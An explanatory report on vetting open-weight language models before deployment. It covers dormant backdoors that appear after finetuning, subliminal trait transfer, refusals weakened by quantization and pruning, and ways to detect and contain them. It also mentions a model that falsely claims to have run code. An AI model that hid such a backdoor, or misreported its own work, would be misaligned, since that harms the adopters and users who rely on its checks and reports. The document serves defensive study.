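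The student may also learn a slightly different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. In three quarters of the paper's 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A tester who knew exactly what was wrong with the teacher could therefore still test the student for a different trait from the one it had learned.

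These findings give an adopter another reason to care about lineage. Suppose Brackwell builds on Qwen and pays a contractor for 20,000 extra training conversations, which the contractor generates with a renamed Qwen model. Any odd trait in the contractor's model could pass to Brackwell's assistant through conversations that look normal. The risk would be much lower if the contractor used an unrelated model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, while Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

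Brackwell could also cause the problem without a contractor. After a year, it might train a new version of the assistant on the old version's conversations. If both versions came from the same base model, the new one could inherit faults that staff thought they had filtered out. The bill of materials should therefore list which model wrote each batch of training data and what that model was built from.

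### Deliberately dormant behaviour

All of these changes can happen unintentionally. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and separate work by Gloaguen and colleagues show that a publisher could also deliberately release a model that shows no problems in testing but misbehaves after an adopter's ordinary finetuning. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a publisher could later recover much of an adopter's finetuning data from the finetuned model.

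Gloaguen and colleagues worked with small language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes another demonstration, on image models, and reports that security researchers have no record of that attack in deployed systems. The other papers also describe experiments rather than incidents. The lack of known cases is only somewhat reassuring, because an adopter that noticed its assistant misbehaving after finetuning would probably blame its own data and might never report it.

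If a model refuses fewer requests after finetuning, the adopter would usually be right to suspect its own data or training method first. Finetuning on ordinary programming examples made a Llama model that no one had tampered with refuse far fewer requests, so even a large drop in refusals is weak evidence of sabotage. Finetuning a reference model on the same conversations would help Brackwell tell sabotage from an ordinary side effect.

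The data-recovery experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, a range that includes many models companies deploy. Brackwell's conversations contain names, addresses and order histories, and the assistant doesn't need real ones to learn how to handle a return. Removing these details before training would limit what anyone could recover, whether or not the publisher was honest.

### Compression and merging

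Brackwell may alter the model again after finetuning. Engineers often quantize a model so that it can run on cheaper hardware. For example, they may round each 16-bit weight to 4 bits, which reduces the number of values it can take from tens of thousands to 16. They may also prune the model by removing weights that seem unimportant.

Average scores can hide the effects. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research in which quantization changed 5 to 13.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. For example, if 60 of Brackwell's 1,000 test answers became wrong and 50 others became right, accuracy would fall by one percentage point, but 110 customers would get a different outcome. On tests of social bias, up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and answers the model had been uncertain about were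 the most likely to change.

Refusals can weaken too. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that after 4-bit quantization, without any finetuning, models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Pruning 10 or 20 percent of the weights also weakened refusals, though how much varied between models. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) suggests that refusals depend partly on small, specialized weights, which a pruning program treats as unimportant because the model writes fluently without them. If so, a pruned assistant could write as well as before while refusing fewer harmful requests.

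Merging combines two models of the same shape into one, often by averaging their weights. Brackwell might merge its refund assistant with a model that is better at Spanish, hoping to get both abilities without more training. But the merged model's behaviour is not necessarily an average of the original models' behaviour, because a network multiplies weights together in successive layers. For example, if one tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 1, and another multiplies its input by 1 and then by 2, both double the input. Averaging their weights gives 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply the input by 2.25.

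Nobody can work out such differences by hand in a model with billions of weights, and good test results for both parents don't show how the merged model will handle a refund request. A merged model also has two sets of ancestors, so if Brackwell found the Spanish model on a hub, it would have to check that model's licence, publisher and earlier versions as carefully as it had checked its first choice.

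## Which checks would catch behaviour that appears only after finetuning

Even if Brackwell's candidate model passes every check as downloaded, Brackwell has to examine it again after finetuning to catch behaviour that appears only then.

### What the earlier checks still contribute

Hashes, file scans and hub signals can't detect dormant behaviour, but they support the checks that can. Brackwell can use a hash to confirm that the weights it finetunes for launch are the ones it finetuned in the trial. A file scan protects the computers that run the trial. The model's lineage helps Brackwell avoid choosing a reference model that shares an ancestor with the candidate, and so might share its fault.

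The model's hub page may also contain evidence from people who have already finetuned it. Gloaguen and colleagues urge users to report on model-sharing sites any unexpected behaviour that follows a modification, so Brackwell should search the discussion threads for such reports. It could also download and test a few models that others have finetuned from the candidate, which would be similar to running several trial finetunes without paying for them. This approach is plausible but untested, and any fault it reveals might come from the other developer's finetuning data.

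Testing the downloaded model before finetuning provides a baseline. Without one, Brackwell couldn't tell whether a 12 percent failure rate after finetuning meant the model had become better or worse.

Scanning the downloaded model's weights helps least. Help Net Security describes a test of six published defences on image models with a backdoor that worked only after customization and only with a trigger. Most of the compromised models passed as clean before customization.

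### The trial finetune

A trial finetune should copy the planned product as closely as possible:

1. Run the full behavioural test set on the downloaded model and save every answer.
2. Finetune a copy on the real training data, with the method and settings planned for the product.
3. Compress the result if the product will use a compressed model.
4. Run the same tests again with the same standing instructions, chat template and judge.
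5. Compare the two sets of answers one by one as well as on average.

The test set has to cover more than the product's main task. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) finetuned a compromised model on ordinary examples of using software tools. Afterwards it chose the correct tool call in 79 percent of ordinary test cases, but its rate of harmful actions on a separate test had risen from 1 to 98.7 percent. A company that measured only tool-call accuracy might have launched the model.

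The rate of harmful actions also rose, from 27 to 89 percent, in a second test using tools that had played no part in the planted behaviour. Brackwell should therefore test every tool its assistant can use, including the order lookup, even if it is mainly worried about refunds. It should also repeat its tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and needless refusals.

Finetuning a model of moderate size takes a modest amount of compute. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to finetune an 8-billion-parameter model on about 7,200 examples. Five passes through the examples took at most two and a half hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At that speed, one pass through Brackwell's 60,000 conversations would take about four hours, or somewhat longer if they are long.

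Brackwell can often get an early warning. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, planted behaviour emerged after a few hundred training steps of 32 examples each. Brackwell could save a copy of its model after 10,000 conversations, test it, and stop the run if the results were alarming. It would still need to test the final version, because refusals could weaken later in the run.

### Repeats and cheaper substitutes

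A clean result from one finetuning trial is evidence only about the dataset and settings used. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests of a small compromised model, the planted behaviour appeared in 0.1 percent of replies after finetuning on a general instruction dataset, but in 11 to 48 percent after finetuning on three more specialized datasets. Average rates also ranged from 0.2 to 44 percent depending on the finetuning method and learning rate.

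Brackwell should first run the trial with the exact settings it plans to use. It can then repeat the trial with different random seeds, a second learning rate and at least one unrelated public dataset. The different seeds show how much the result varies by chance. The other runs help because Brackwell's data and settings will probably change over the years, and a behaviour that stays dormant after one finetune might appear after another.

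Twelve runs would cover two models, two learning rates and three seeds. At four hours each, they would take about 50 hours of chip time, or about $150 at an assumed $3 an hour.

Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest quantizing the downloaded model to 4 bits or adding small random numbers to its weights as substitutes for finetuning. Either change can disturb the model enough to reveal dormant behaviour. In their test, 4-bit quantization raised the rate of planted behaviour from 0.3 to 91.8 percent, and adding noise raised it to as much as 99.1 percent. Quantizing to 8 bits had almost no effect.

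These results are impressive for checks that take minutes, but they come from one planted behaviour in a model with 1 billion parameters. A clean result would be weak evidence about a larger model or a different behaviour. A bad result would not prove tampering, since 4-bit quantization can also weaken refusals in untampered models. Brackwell could reasonably run both checks on every candidate before paying for a trial finetune, as long as they do not replace it.

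### Comparing the result with a reference model

If the candidate gets worse in the trial, the cause could be Brackwell's data, its training method or the candidate itself. Finetuning a reference model in the same way helps separate the candidate's contribution from the effects of the data and training method.

In this invented example, Brackwell gives both models 500 requests that they should refuse and counts how often they comply:

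| | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 3% | 30% | 27 points |
| Reference model | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Excess rise | | | 19 points |

The excess rise is:

(30 − 3) − (12 − 4) = 19 percentage points

Brackwell should first ask whether chance could explain it. If the four measurements are independent, the standard error of the excess is:

√[Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] = √[(0.029 + 0.210 + 0.038 + 0.106) / 500] ≈ 0.028

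Here *p* is each of the four failure rates and *n* is 500. The 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error, or 5 points either way, so the choice of test requests is very unlikely to account for all 19 points. But this margin doesn't include the variation between training runs, which exceeded 19 points in one of Cao and colleagues' cases, so Brackwell needs the results from the repeated seeds before it can treat the difference as real.

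If the excess persists, it would justify withholding approval, reading the failures for a pattern and finetuning a second reference model. It would also be a good reason to prefer the first reference model, whatever went wrong with the candidate. However, that model's 12 percent failure rate would probably also be too high for launch, so Brackwell would still have to improve its data or training.

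The result would not justify accusing the publisher of sabotage, because ordinary finetuning weakens refusals more in some untampered models than in others. This happened with Gloaguen and colleagues' two untampered Llama models. After finetuning on the same programming data, the larger model's jailbreak rate rose by 19.6 points more than the smaller one's, almost the same difference as in Brackwell's example.

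Known cases of tampering have produced larger differences. Lee and colleagues finetuned a compromised model and its clean original on the same mathematics problems. The compromised model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 61.5 percent, while the original's rose from 0.5 to 9.5 percent, so the compromised model's increase was 52.5 points larger. In equivalent comparisons by Gloaguen and colleagues, the compromised models' increases were 41 to 73 points larger.

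These figures would make a poor threshold for sabotage. The researchers could compare the tampered model with the same model before tampering, which an adopter almost never has. A planted behaviour could also be weaker than the ones they studied. Cao and colleagues saw an untampered model's compliance with harmful requests rise by more than 80 points after full finetuning, so even a very large excess can have an innocent cause.

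The training data can also affect the two models differently. If a model related to the candidate wrote some of Brackwell's training conversations, subliminal learning could pass on a trait to the candidate but not to an unrelated reference model. The comparison would then implicate the candidate even though the trait came from the data. Brackwell could test this by repeating both finetunes with only the conversations that people wrote.

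### Comparing a model's internals before and after

A trial finetune gives Brackwell two closely related versions of a model, which it often didn't have when it scanned the download. It can run both on the same prompts and look for unexpected differences in their internal activity.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, uses this approach to detect harmful examples in finetuning data. CANARY relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. It discards features that mostly reflect writing style and measures what remains of the change:

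score = |filtered(*h*_after − *h*_before)|²

where *h* is the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt. The test needs only 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and doesn't generate any text, though someone has to train the autoencoder on the original model first.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless training data. CANARY distinguished the affected models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000 when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful, which would be 600 conversations in Brackwell's data. A method based on the models' written answers detected nothing until harmful examples made up 7.5 percent of the data. Finetuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not cause false alarms.

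CANARY's main results are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study had 2 billion. When Parekh tested CANARY on four models with 5 percent harmful data, its AUC was at least 0.95 for three of them. It is therefore promising for detecting bad finetuning data, but its near-perfect scores may not hold for the larger models that companies often use.

CANARY is less suited to finding a fault in the base model, because it judges a finetuned model against a clean finetune of the same base. If the base model contained dormant behaviour, the supposedly clean finetune might activate it too, and the two finetunes would look alike. Brackwell can't avoid this by using the reference model's scores, because the scale of the scores varies enormously between models. Using CANARY to detect dormant behaviour is also untested.

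Activation matching, which trains a public model to imitate a suspect one, avoids that weakness because it doesn't need a clean version of the suspect model. Brackwell could apply it to the finetuned candidate. Haselhorst and colleagues estimate that it requires roughly one short finetuning run per suspect model, but they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also warn that when a difference arises during later training, reviewers can't tell from it whether anyone intended it.

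### Screening the finetuning data

Brackwell can prevent some unintended changes by checking its conversations before training. The simplest check is for staff to read a random sample and search the rest for known problems, such as excuses that a former manager invented.

Persona vectors offer a way to look for less obvious problems. A persona vector is the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or dishonesty:

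*v* = average activity on replies with the trait − average activity on replies without it

Brackwell could screen each conversation by measuring how much further the human agent's reply points along *v* than the reply the model would have written. Staff could read the highest-scoring conversations first, since those would be the most likely to push the model toward the trait.

Some evidence suggests that these directions are stable enough to be useful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from an early stage of pretraining could still steer the fully trained model. A direction that survives that much training will probably survive finetuning on support conversations too.

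*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far a trait spreads beyond the subject of the training data. With full finetuning, the rate of a trait on that subject and its rate on other subjects often followed a simple relationship:

probit(rate on other subjects) ≈ *a* + *b* × probit(rate on the training subject)

The probit function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* is −1 and *b* is 1. A model that was dishonest in 50 percent of its refund replies would then be dishonest in about 16 percent of its replies on other subjects. If it was dishonest in 84 percent of its refund replies, it would be dishonest in about 50 percent of its other replies. Brackwell would have to finetune and test several models to find the real values, so this method could reduce later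 testing but could not replace the first trial.

Data screening is useful against unintended drift, but it can miss a trait that passes through apparently unrelated data. It also can't reveal dormant behaviour in the base model, because the finetuning conversations may be harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) warns that even a harmful finetuning dataset can look innocuous. It proposes having an AI agent investigate the finetuned model and judge whether the finetuning was malicious. The method is for companies that let customers finetune their models, but an adopter could use a similar agent to widen its own tests.

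### Protecting good behaviour during finetuning

Some defences try to prevent a change instead of detecting it. Lee and colleagues' LookAhead Defense first records how the downloaded model responds to 50 harmful requests. It pairs each request with a harmless version, such as a request to install a program from its official site instead of an untrusted link. Before each training step, it estimates the effect of the step and adds a penalty if the model would become worse in either of two ways:

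loss = task loss + μ × average[max(0, *a*) + max(0, *b*)]

Here *a* measures how much less likely a step would make the original safe response to the harmful request, *b* measures how much more likely it would make the same response to the harmless version, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A step that does neither kind of damage has no penalty.

The compromised model that gave 61.5 percent harmful answers after ordinary finetuning gave 1 percent with the defence, and it refused 2 percent of harmless requests. Simply mixing the 50 examples into the training data also stopped the harmful answers, but the model then refused 44 percent of harmless requests. On the clean original, the defence reduced harmful answers from 9.5 percent to zero, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.6 to 9.6 percent and mathematics scores fell slightly.

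This defence could therefore help an adopter even if its base model is honest. Brackwell could write 50 improper refund requests and pair each with a valid one. However, Lee and colleagues tested harmful requests and tool use, not refund decisions, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. The defence also depends on the downloaded model behaving well on the recorded examples, so Brackwell would have to check its responses to them first.

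Brackwell should still run its first trial without the defence, because the defence might suppress the change that the reference comparison is meant to reveal. Brackwell could then unknowingly adopt a suspicious model.

### Retesting after every later finetune

Each new finetune produces a different model, so Brackwell has to repeat the full behavioural tests every time. Lee and colleagues finetuned a compromised model on harmless data, first mathematics, then medical research questions, then programming. It gave harmful answers 61.5 percent of the time after the first round, 64.5 percent after the second and 73 percent after the third.

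Brackwell should compare each new version with both the original download and the previous version. If the failure rate rises by 2 percentage points with each monthly update, no single update may look alarming, but the rate will be 24 points higher after a year. Brackwell also needs to add test cases as its products and policies change, while keeping a fixed set for comparison.

The reference model needs finetuning again only when something changes substantially, such as the training method or the source of the data, or when the candidate fails a test it used to pass. For routine updates, retesting the product itself is probably enough.

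### How the checks compare

The table covers unintended drift and two forms of deliberately dormant behaviour. "Untested" means the check might help but lacks direct evidence for that case.

| Check | Unintended drift | Dormant behaviour on ordinary prompts | Dormant behaviour that also needs a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub signals, hashes and file scans | No | No | No |
| Tests of the download | Baseline only | Baseline only | Baseline only |
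| Weight scan of the download | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 4-bit or added-noise test | Untested as a forecast | Worked on one small model | Untested |
| Trial finetune with full tests | Yes | Yes, if the trial activates it | Only if a test contains the trigger |
| Repeated trials | Show how much results vary | Improve the chance of activation | Little help without the trigger |
| Reference model | Shows whether the change is unusual | Shows whether the change is unusual | No help until the behaviour appears |
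| Weight scan of the finetuned model | No | Poorly suited | Untested |
| Comparison of internals | Detected harmful data in small models | Untested | Untested |
| Screening of finetuning data | Sometimes | No | No |
| Retests after later finetunes | Yes | Yes, if activated | Only if a test contains the trigger |

If Brackwell could run only one of these checks, it should choose the trial finetune with full tests. It detects the most common problem, unintended drift, and has a good chance of detecting dormant behaviour that doesn't need a trigger. The reference model should come next because it helps Brackwell decide what to do about a bad result.

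### Why a trigger makes detection harder

If a dormant behaviour also needs a trigger, an adopter will see it only after finetuning the model and including the trigger in a prompt. The adopter can finetune the model but usually doesn't know the trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues tested such a model after finetuning and found the planted behaviour in 40 to 68 percent of replies when the prompt contained the trigger, but in no more than 0.4 percent when it didn't. Brackwell's candidate could contain a behaviour like this and still look as good as the reference model on every ordinary test.

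After finetuning, the problem becomes finding an ordinary backdoor, so Brackwell can run a weight scan on the finetuned model. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model repeating text from when the backdoor was planted. It is unclear how well this would work on a backdoor that has only just become active, or whether the adopter's own training would hide the evidence. Help Net Security lists other proposals, including testing customization alone and the trigger alone, but these are directions for research.

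Kane and colleagues' method is the most promising because it doesn't require the trigger. They call it limited-parameter finetuning. An auditor writes examples of a feared behaviour, trains the model on them while changing only a small random share of its weights, and watches how readily it learns. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should learn to show it openly with less training. The main measure is:

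recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights / behaviour score after training all of them

The researchers built five models with hidden faults, such as failing to mention obvious dangers, and five controls without them. Ten prompting techniques, with 100 replies each, could not distinguish the faulty models from the controls. Finetuning only some of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs. Training 3 to 10 percent of the weights gave the clearest difference for most of the faults.

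It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but the researchers' ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. When they trained 5 percent of the weights in a LoRA adapter, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. The share was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

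Brackwell could apply the method to its finetuned candidate and its finetuned reference model, using a few hundred examples of an assistant approving improper refunds. If the candidate learned the behaviour much more readily than the reference model, Brackwell would have a reason to investigate. Each run on an 8-billion-parameter model took Kane and colleagues 14 to 89 minutes on one chip, so Brackwell could realistically check several feared behaviours.

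The method has not been tried on behaviour that needs both finetuning and a trigger, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses hidden behaviour or raises false alarms. It doesn't reveal the trigger, and it needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, although they don't have to match exactly. Brackwell would probably think of improper refunds but might not think to test whether the assistant recommends one brand of kettle too often.

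### Limiting the harm from a missed fault

Even a careful adopter can miss a triggered behaviour, so Brackwell should limit what the assistant can do. Microsoft recommends several layers of defence, including monitoring in production. The measures below are mostly ordinary engineering precautions, and they are useful even if nobody knows why the model fails.

**Narrow permissions.** The refund system should use ordinary software to reject any request from the assistant unless the order exists, is recent enough to return and has not already been refunded. Each refund is limited to $100, but if a trigger phrase spread online and 1,000 people used it in a day, Brackwell could lose $100,000. A daily limit of $2,000 on automatic refunds would cap that loss, with staff handling any further requests. The assistant should also be able to read only the current customer's orders, so that it can't disclose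 anyone else's.

**Output monitoring.** Brackwell should record the assistant's tool calls as well as its messages, because the assistant could make an improper payment while replying politely. An automatic system could alert staff when refunds rise sharply or several successful requests contain the same unusual phrase. Staff should also review a random sample, since a slow or unexpected problem may not trigger an alert. If Brackwell uses a second model as a monitor, it should choose one from an unrelated publisher, because that model is less likely to share the assistant's faults.

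**Staged release.** Brackwell could start with a small share of its customers. If it has 400 conversations a day and sends 5 percent of them to the new assistant, the assistant will handle 280 in two weeks. A fault that affects 1 percent of conversations would then have about a 94 percent chance of occurring at least once, though someone would still have to notice it. Staged release works well for catching drift that the tests missed, but much less well against a trigger, because an attacker can wait until the assistant is available to everyone.

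Going back to last month's assistant won't help if both versions came from the same faulty base model. The reference model is a better replacement because it comes from an unrelated publisher and Brackwell has already finetuned and tested it. Brackwell would need to bring it up to launch standard, update it when refund policies change, and occasionally practise switching to it. Until it is ready, the fallback can be to turn off automatic refunds and send those customers to staff.

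## What assurance a publisher could credibly give

Brackwell can finetune a candidate, test it thoroughly and still miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The publisher knows far more about the model, including what data went into it and who could change the weights during training. It could tell Brackwell that the model is sound, but a publisher that had planted a backdoor would say the same thing.

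An assurance is credible if Brackwell, or a third party it trusts, can check it. An assurance that nobody can check still deserves some belief if a false one would cost the publisher dearly. Lying is a bad bet when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone discovers the lie, *L* is what the publisher would then lose, and *G* is what it gains by lying. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lie is worth $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of discovery. It is a bad bet only if the publisher would lose more than $20 million when caught. A large company with paying customers might lose that much, but an anonymous account on a model hub has almost nothing to lose. Promises are also weakest for well-hidden faults, because *p* is smallest for those.

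### Publishing the training data and code

The simplest way to make training checkable is to publish everything that went into it. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes publishers that release only weights, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, from those that also release their data and code, such as Ai2, which makes the OLMo models. NVIDIA falls in between because it releases much but not all of the data for its Nemotron models.

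Full disclosure is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

If Brackwell had the training data, it could investigate a suspicion. If its assistant recommended one brand of kettle too often, an engineer could search the text for that brand. Outsiders could also check whether the text included questions from public benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, researchers without the data can't study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different groups. But searching is much less useful when nobody knows what to look for, because the text can run to trillions of tokens.

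Some publishers also release intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* describes a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every stage, from pretraining to the final round of reinforcement learning. An adopter can use these for weight scans that need an earlier version of the model for comparison. If an odd behaviour appears in one checkpoint but not the one before, the data used between them is the first place to look for the cause.

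A fully open model can perform well. Apertus, a Swiss model family, has 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, in the publisher's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than every model of similar size it was compared with, including the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B. OLMo 3 was the best of the fully open models of that size at mathematics and programming. A refund assistant depends more on following instructions than on mathematics, so Brackwell should at least shortlist Apertus and run its own tests.

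Disclosing the training data gives only partial assurance. Anyone can read the published data, but the publisher might also have trained on other data. To rule that out, someone has to show that the published data produces the published weights.

### Checking the training by repeating it

Few organizations could afford to check a model by training it again, and those that did would get slightly different weights. Computers round after almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

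One response is to repeat only parts of the training and tolerate small differences. In the method described in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the publisher hands over its checkpoints, its settings and the order in which it used the data. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, retrains to the next and measures roughly:

relative error = (distance between retrained and reported weights) / (distance the weights moved in that segment)

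A small error supports the publisher's account of how the model was trained. The verifier also looks for unusual jumps in the model's loss and in the size of its weight changes. These checks take far less compute than full retraining, but because they tolerate small errors, a publisher could still cheat. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods could miss a backdoor, because planting one can take only a few pieces of data.

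*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective repetition to finetuning done by an outside contractor. The contractor's system seals a record of the loss and the size of each weight update, and the auditor uses these records to decide which segments of the training to repeat. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method reduced the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent when the trainer had used the wrong learning rate. It increased the time by 38 percent when the trainer had skipped updates in a way that didn't look suspicious in the records. *ReplayAudit* also includes a working prototype for a 7-billion-parameter model.

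Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by writing software that performs every sum in a fixed order and draws the same random numbers on any supported machine. They then trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, and released its data, its code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with a suitable computer, including some Macs, can repeat a step and should get the same result, down to the last bit.

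One person can't repeat the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. The training took roughly 85,000 steps at its main batch size. If a publisher had slipped undisclosed data into one of them, an auditor who repeated 1,000 random steps would have about a 1 percent chance of picking that step. The assurance is complete only when volunteers have checked every step.

Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 H100 chips, and Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made it about five times as costly as ordinary training. They used a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, and their model scores worse on benchmarks. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software for the arithmetic. Open-1B is good evidence that exact auditing is possible, but Brackwell would probably not want to build its assistant on the model.

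### Attestation by secure hardware

A publisher could instead train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the computer's operator can't read or alter it. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a record of the software running there, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended it to the training, finetuning and testing of language models. For finetuning, the process works as follows:

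1. The protected software hashes the starting model, the settings and the training data as it reads them.
2. It finetunes the model on a chip that runs in a confidential mode and supplies its own signed report.
3. It hashes the finished model.
4. The processor signs all these hashes together with a record of the software itself.

Training software usually draws examples in random order, which would change an ordinary hash of the data. The system therefore uses a hash that stays the same whatever the order.

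Brackwell could compare the final hash with the hash of its download. A match would show that a known program had produced this model from a particular starting model and dataset. The publisher wouldn't have to reveal the data, though an auditor with a copy could confirm that the copy matched the dataset in the record.

Recording all this added little time to finetuning. Finetuning Llama 3.1 8B took about 262 minutes with recording and 258 without, and the largest slowdown among the three finetuned models was 2.3 percent. The runs without recording used the same protected environment, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the protection itself.

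Attestation could also make a bill of materials more trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute notes that nobody can confirm such a document by retraining the model. It describes a small demonstration in which a security chip in the computer binds the inputs of a finetuning run to its output, so the publisher can't later list a different starting model.

Pretraining is hard to attest because of its scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues used one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, and left training across many machines to future work. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged attestation better suited to limited tasks on one chip than to the largest training runs. Support is improving. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers several GPUs in one system and the links between them.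 That makes it more practical to attest the finetuning of larger models, but pretraining can involve thousands of chips.

It also matters who owns the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers with physical access to a server had extracted attestation keys. The publisher often owns the server, yet the attestation is supposed to establish the publisher's honesty. An attestation from a machine in an independent cloud company's data centre would be more convincing, because the publisher would need the company's help to tamper with the machine.

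### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The publisher commits to its data and weights by releasing short fingerprints of them. It then proves that a stated calculation on the committed data and weights gives a stated result, without revealing the data or weights.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain sumcheck, one of the main techniques. Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums. In each round of sumcheck, the verifier sends a random number and the publisher's answer halves the remaining problem. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. A publisher that cheats at any point will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer to one of the random numbers.

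Producing a proof takes much longer than checking one, which usually takes seconds at most. Proving a single LoRA finetuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes about two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, and these total about 2.9 terabytes for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The software handles one layer at a time so that the work fits on a single chip.

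Proving every training step may be practical for finetuning. A run on 60,000 conversations in batches of 32 has 1,875 steps. At two to four minutes per step, the proof would take about three to five days, or longer if larger batches slowed it. Proving every step is impractical for pretraining. If the same slowdown applied, a run that normally takes a month would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

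In the method from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the publisher commits to the finished model's weights, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the publisher proves what score the committed model gets. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token text takes 131 seconds. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took, but the proof also doesn't show what training data the publisher used.

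This would be useful to customers of a closed model such as Composer 2, who can't run the weights themselves. Brackwell has its candidate's weights and can run the test itself, but it can still require the publisher to freeze the model before an independent tester chooses the questions, so that the publisher can't train the model to do well on them.

| Evidence about training | What it shows | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
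|---|---|---|---|
| Published data and code | What the publisher says it used | Loss of secrecy | Models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Repetition with a tolerance | The data roughly accounts for the weights | Retraining selected segments | A 7-billion-parameter finetuning prototype |
| Exact repetition | The data and code produced these exact weights | About five times ordinary training | One 1.61-billion-parameter model |
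| Secure hardware | A known program produced the model from recorded inputs | Up to 2.3 percent more time for finetuning, plus the protected hardware | Finetuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters on one GPU |
| Cryptographic proof | Each finetuning step followed the stated calculation | About 1,000 times ordinary finetuning | LoRA finetuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters |

Even perfect evidence about training can't show that the data was harmless. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an exact audit doesn't remove a model's biases. Brackwell also can't tell from an accurate training record whether the model will keep refusing improper requests after finetuning, so it needs evidence about finetuning too.

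### Publishing the results of finetuning

A publisher could finetune its own model on several public datasets before release and publish test results from before and after each finetune. It would also release the settings, test questions, scoring software and finetuned versions so that others could check the results. Brackwell could rerun one of the finetunes, and if the result didn't match, it would have a reason to distrust the rest.

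*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI finetuned its gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The full paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI also trained the model to stop refusing requests, which did not harm its other abilities. OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3 and of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Overall, the finetuned gpt-oss was less capable than o3 in biology and hacking.

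OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could deliberately make the model, while Brackwell wants to know how ordinary support conversations would affect it. The two exercises need similar equipment and skills, so a publisher that can run OpenAI's tests can also run Brackwell's.

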